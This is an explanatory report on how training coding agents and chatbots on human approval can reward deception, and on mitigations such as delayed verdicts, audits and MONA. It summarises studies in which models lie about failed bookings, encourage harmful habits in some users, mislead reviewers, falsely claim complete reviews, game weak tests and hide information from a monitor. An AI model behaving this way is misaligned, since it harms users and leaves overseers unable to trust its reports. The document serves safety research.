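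In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to act as if it had never tried to book.

In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as drug use. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It used background information about each user to tell the two groups apart, and could do so even when that information didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

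Harm to so few users barely affects the overall approval rate. If training raised approval among the 2% from 40% to 90%, overall approval would rise by one point. By the formula for comparing approval rates, detecting a rise from 60% to 61% would take about 37,500 labels for each version, and the higher rate would look like an improvement. Standard tests also missed the harm. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original's. The model's written reasoning was also unreliable for detecting harm, because in it the model usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

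Williams and colleagues used no real users and describe some of their settings as unrealistic. Their experiment shows that KTO can find such a strategy when a minority of users reward it, but it doesn't measure how many real users would do so.

### Reviewers who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published the same year, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes mistakes harder for human reviewers to catch. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with limits of three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The reviewers didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

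| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, predictor trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, predictor trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. The reviewers hadn't become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

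In a pilot study, reviewers had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. The reward included no human verdicts. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the human reviewers wrote, although training hadn't used those tests. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the model improved at the task and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

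Such training also makes the next round of labels less useful. If reviewers never rejected a correct program, the earlier noise formula implies that matching perfect reviewers would take about 2.0 times as many labels before training and 3.7 times as many after it. A company that retrains on its own reviewers' verdicts should remeasure their miss rate for each new version of the agent.

### Evidence from newer models and agents

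Both 2024 experiments used models far weaker than today's. Later work has found related behaviour in stronger systems, though it rarely isolates the effect of human approval. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closest to doing so, and reports that fine-tuning on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the same training increased all four kinds of misleading language it measured, including unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading.

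Reviewers often read a coding agent's closing message first, and sometimes read nothing else. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 recent models to review sets of files and report how they had done it. The files always fitted within the models' input limits. The researchers checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

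The agent hadn't looked at every file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. It disclosed the gap in about a fifth of these incomplete runs, claimed a complete review in 52.8% and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. An engineer who approved runs based on the agent's message would have been misled in more than half of the incomplete runs. The study doesn't show that training on approval caused the false claims, but training on such an engineer's verdicts would reward them.

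In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. They used invented documents to teach one copy of each version that its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They taught another copy the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

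An early version of the model broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. By the end of training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. If training on human verdicts has a similar effect, an agent might follow its reviewers' standards only where it expects a review.

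### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes reward hacking a greater risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempt amounts to a bug report that Cursor can use to improve its training.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 separate problems from developers' complaints. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, so developers do catch some false reports. The study also cites an earlier finding that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the final version, which suggests that users are willing to throw work away. OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in a trial with a small number of users, but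 after two days of full public use OpenAI could see that it was a mistake.

But users can only report what they notice. The simulated customer with the failed flight booking gave the model a thumbs-up and would have discovered the lie only later. A user who receives a false claim of a complete file review may never discover it. Tang and colleagues could count only the problems that developers complained about in the conversation, so their figure leaves out false reports that developers didn't notice. They found that problems became less frequent overall, while false reports made up a growing share of them. Even at Cursor, the company discovered the drop in editing through its own monitoring.

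Cursor's argument also holds only if its reward "truly captures what users want". An edit with a security flaw can stay in the codebase for months and count as a success the whole time. Real users are therefore a good check on faults they soon run into, such as a program that doesn't start. For other faults, the company needs information that the user didn't have when giving the verdict.

### Verdicts after the outcome is known

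One way to counter this is to delay the verdict until the person has seen the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied shopping assistants that knew the products' features when the customer did not. They trained one version on verdicts given straight after the conversation and another on verdicts given after the customer had learned how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the verdicts. The researchers then had 200 people try the trained assistants.

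| Measure | Immediate verdicts | Verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers were equally happy with both assistants until they found out what they had bought. The assistant trained on immediate verdicts had learned to make false claims, for example that a television met the customer's requirement for 8K resolution.

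The company could similarly ask its engineers for a second verdict two weeks after they merge a change. At three minutes each, revisiting 300 approved runs would take 15 hours. KTO can use these late labels because it works on stored runs, but they would arrive too late for a five-hour cycle like Cursor's. Late verdicts also reflect problems the agent didn't cause, such as a colleague's faulty change to the same file. And waiting doesn't help with faults that nobody ever discovers.

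### Separate rewards for safety

A developer can also score safety separately and add that score to the reward for approval. This limits the damage only if the safety score has enough weight. If a lie raises the expected reward from approval by 0.5 and lowers the safety score by 0.3, lying still raises the total expected reward when the weight on safety is below 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes a similar failure, in which new rewards weakened the influence of an older one that had been working. Meta's chatbot also drifted towards warm goodbyes, even though separate predictors scored helpfulness and safety.

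A veto avoids the trade-off because no amount of approval can outweigh it. Williams and colleagues tried both approaches. Mixing in general safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the model from lying about a failed booking, but the model learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter didn't flag as harmful.

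OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users look good. This is also a veto, but it doesn't feed back into training, so the model has less opportunity to learn what the veto misses. However, OpenAI may delay good updates because of a tester's vague impression.

### Auditing approved runs

Approved runs are where successful concealment ends up, so the company should check some of them again. Suppose a hidden fault gets past the first reviewer 80% of the time. Its average weight is then 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.2, and training reinforces it. If the company audits 10% of approved runs, always finds the fault and gives those runs a weight of −R, the average becomes

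0.8 × (0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1R) − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.168 − 0.08R

This is negative only if R is above 2.1. If audits find half of the hidden faults, R must be above 4.6, and one mistaken audit then counts as much as nearly eight ordinary denials. Frequent, careful audits are therefore safer than rare ones with large penalties.

*The Verification Horizon*, by the developers of the Qwen models, describes training an agent with rewards from automatic tests instead of people. During training, a monitor searched each run for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online, and reduced the reward when it found one. A reviewing agent regularly read new runs, giving priority to those that had passed, and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved with a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without one rose from 40.22%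 to 60.53%. The same kind of monitor produced these figures, so a task solved with a shortcut it couldn't recognise would count as solved without one.

A second look at the output may not be enough. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples can be misled in the same way as the original reviewers. An auditor needs something the first reviewer lacked, such as more time, a full set of tests or the record of what the agent did. Smyth and colleagues found false claims by comparing the agent's message with the record, and a program can do part of this comparison using few resources.

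Training on the audit results creates another risk. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics, because the faults that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect. The company should therefore keep some audits out of training and use them only to measure how often approved runs contain faults.

### Rewarding each step by its foreseen merit

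Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method that removes the incentive for some tricks without anybody having to detect them. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its own reward plus all the rewards expected later. An early step can therefore earn credit for making a later evaluation easier to fool. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, chooses action a in situation h to maximise only

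r_now(h, a) + r_approval(h, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, which must not depend on what happens afterwards.

Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes a program that has to pass them. Thorough tests earn an approval score of 0.9, and the program then earns 0.5. Weak tests earn 0.8, but any program passes them and earns 1.0. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it reinforces writing weak tests, which total 1.8 against 1.4 for thorough ones. MONA reinforces writing thorough tests because it judges the first step only by its own score, 0.9 against 0.8.

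The researchers tested a version of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the agent wrote tests that were correct but too simple, then wrote programs that passed them but failed a better, hidden set. With MONA and the same rewards, the agent's programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.

In a second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then approved or rejected it based on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, although nationality helped predict the right answer. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary under ordinary training, but not under MONA. The monitor may not have caused this concealment, since the agent behaved in much the same way when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

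MONA doesn't prevent one-step tricks, such as flattery or a false closing message, which earn approval immediately. MONA can also make an agent less capable, because the agent gets no credit for a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first.

The MONA researchers also disagree with Liang and colleagues about showing overseers the outcome. When they based approval for the loan summary on what a fixed copy of the model later decided, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. Liang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by simulating outcomes without reference to what the assistant said. Judging after the outcome exposes promises that turn out to be false, while MONA removes the reward for steps that corrupt a later judgment.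 Judging after the outcome is the riskier choice if the agent can influence the evidence people will use.

The company could apply MONA's idea to the short, separate reviews of test changes suggested earlier. The engineer would judge each change before knowing whether the program passes, and training would give the change no credit for later results. The engineer would still have to recognise a weak test when the agent presents it as an improvement.
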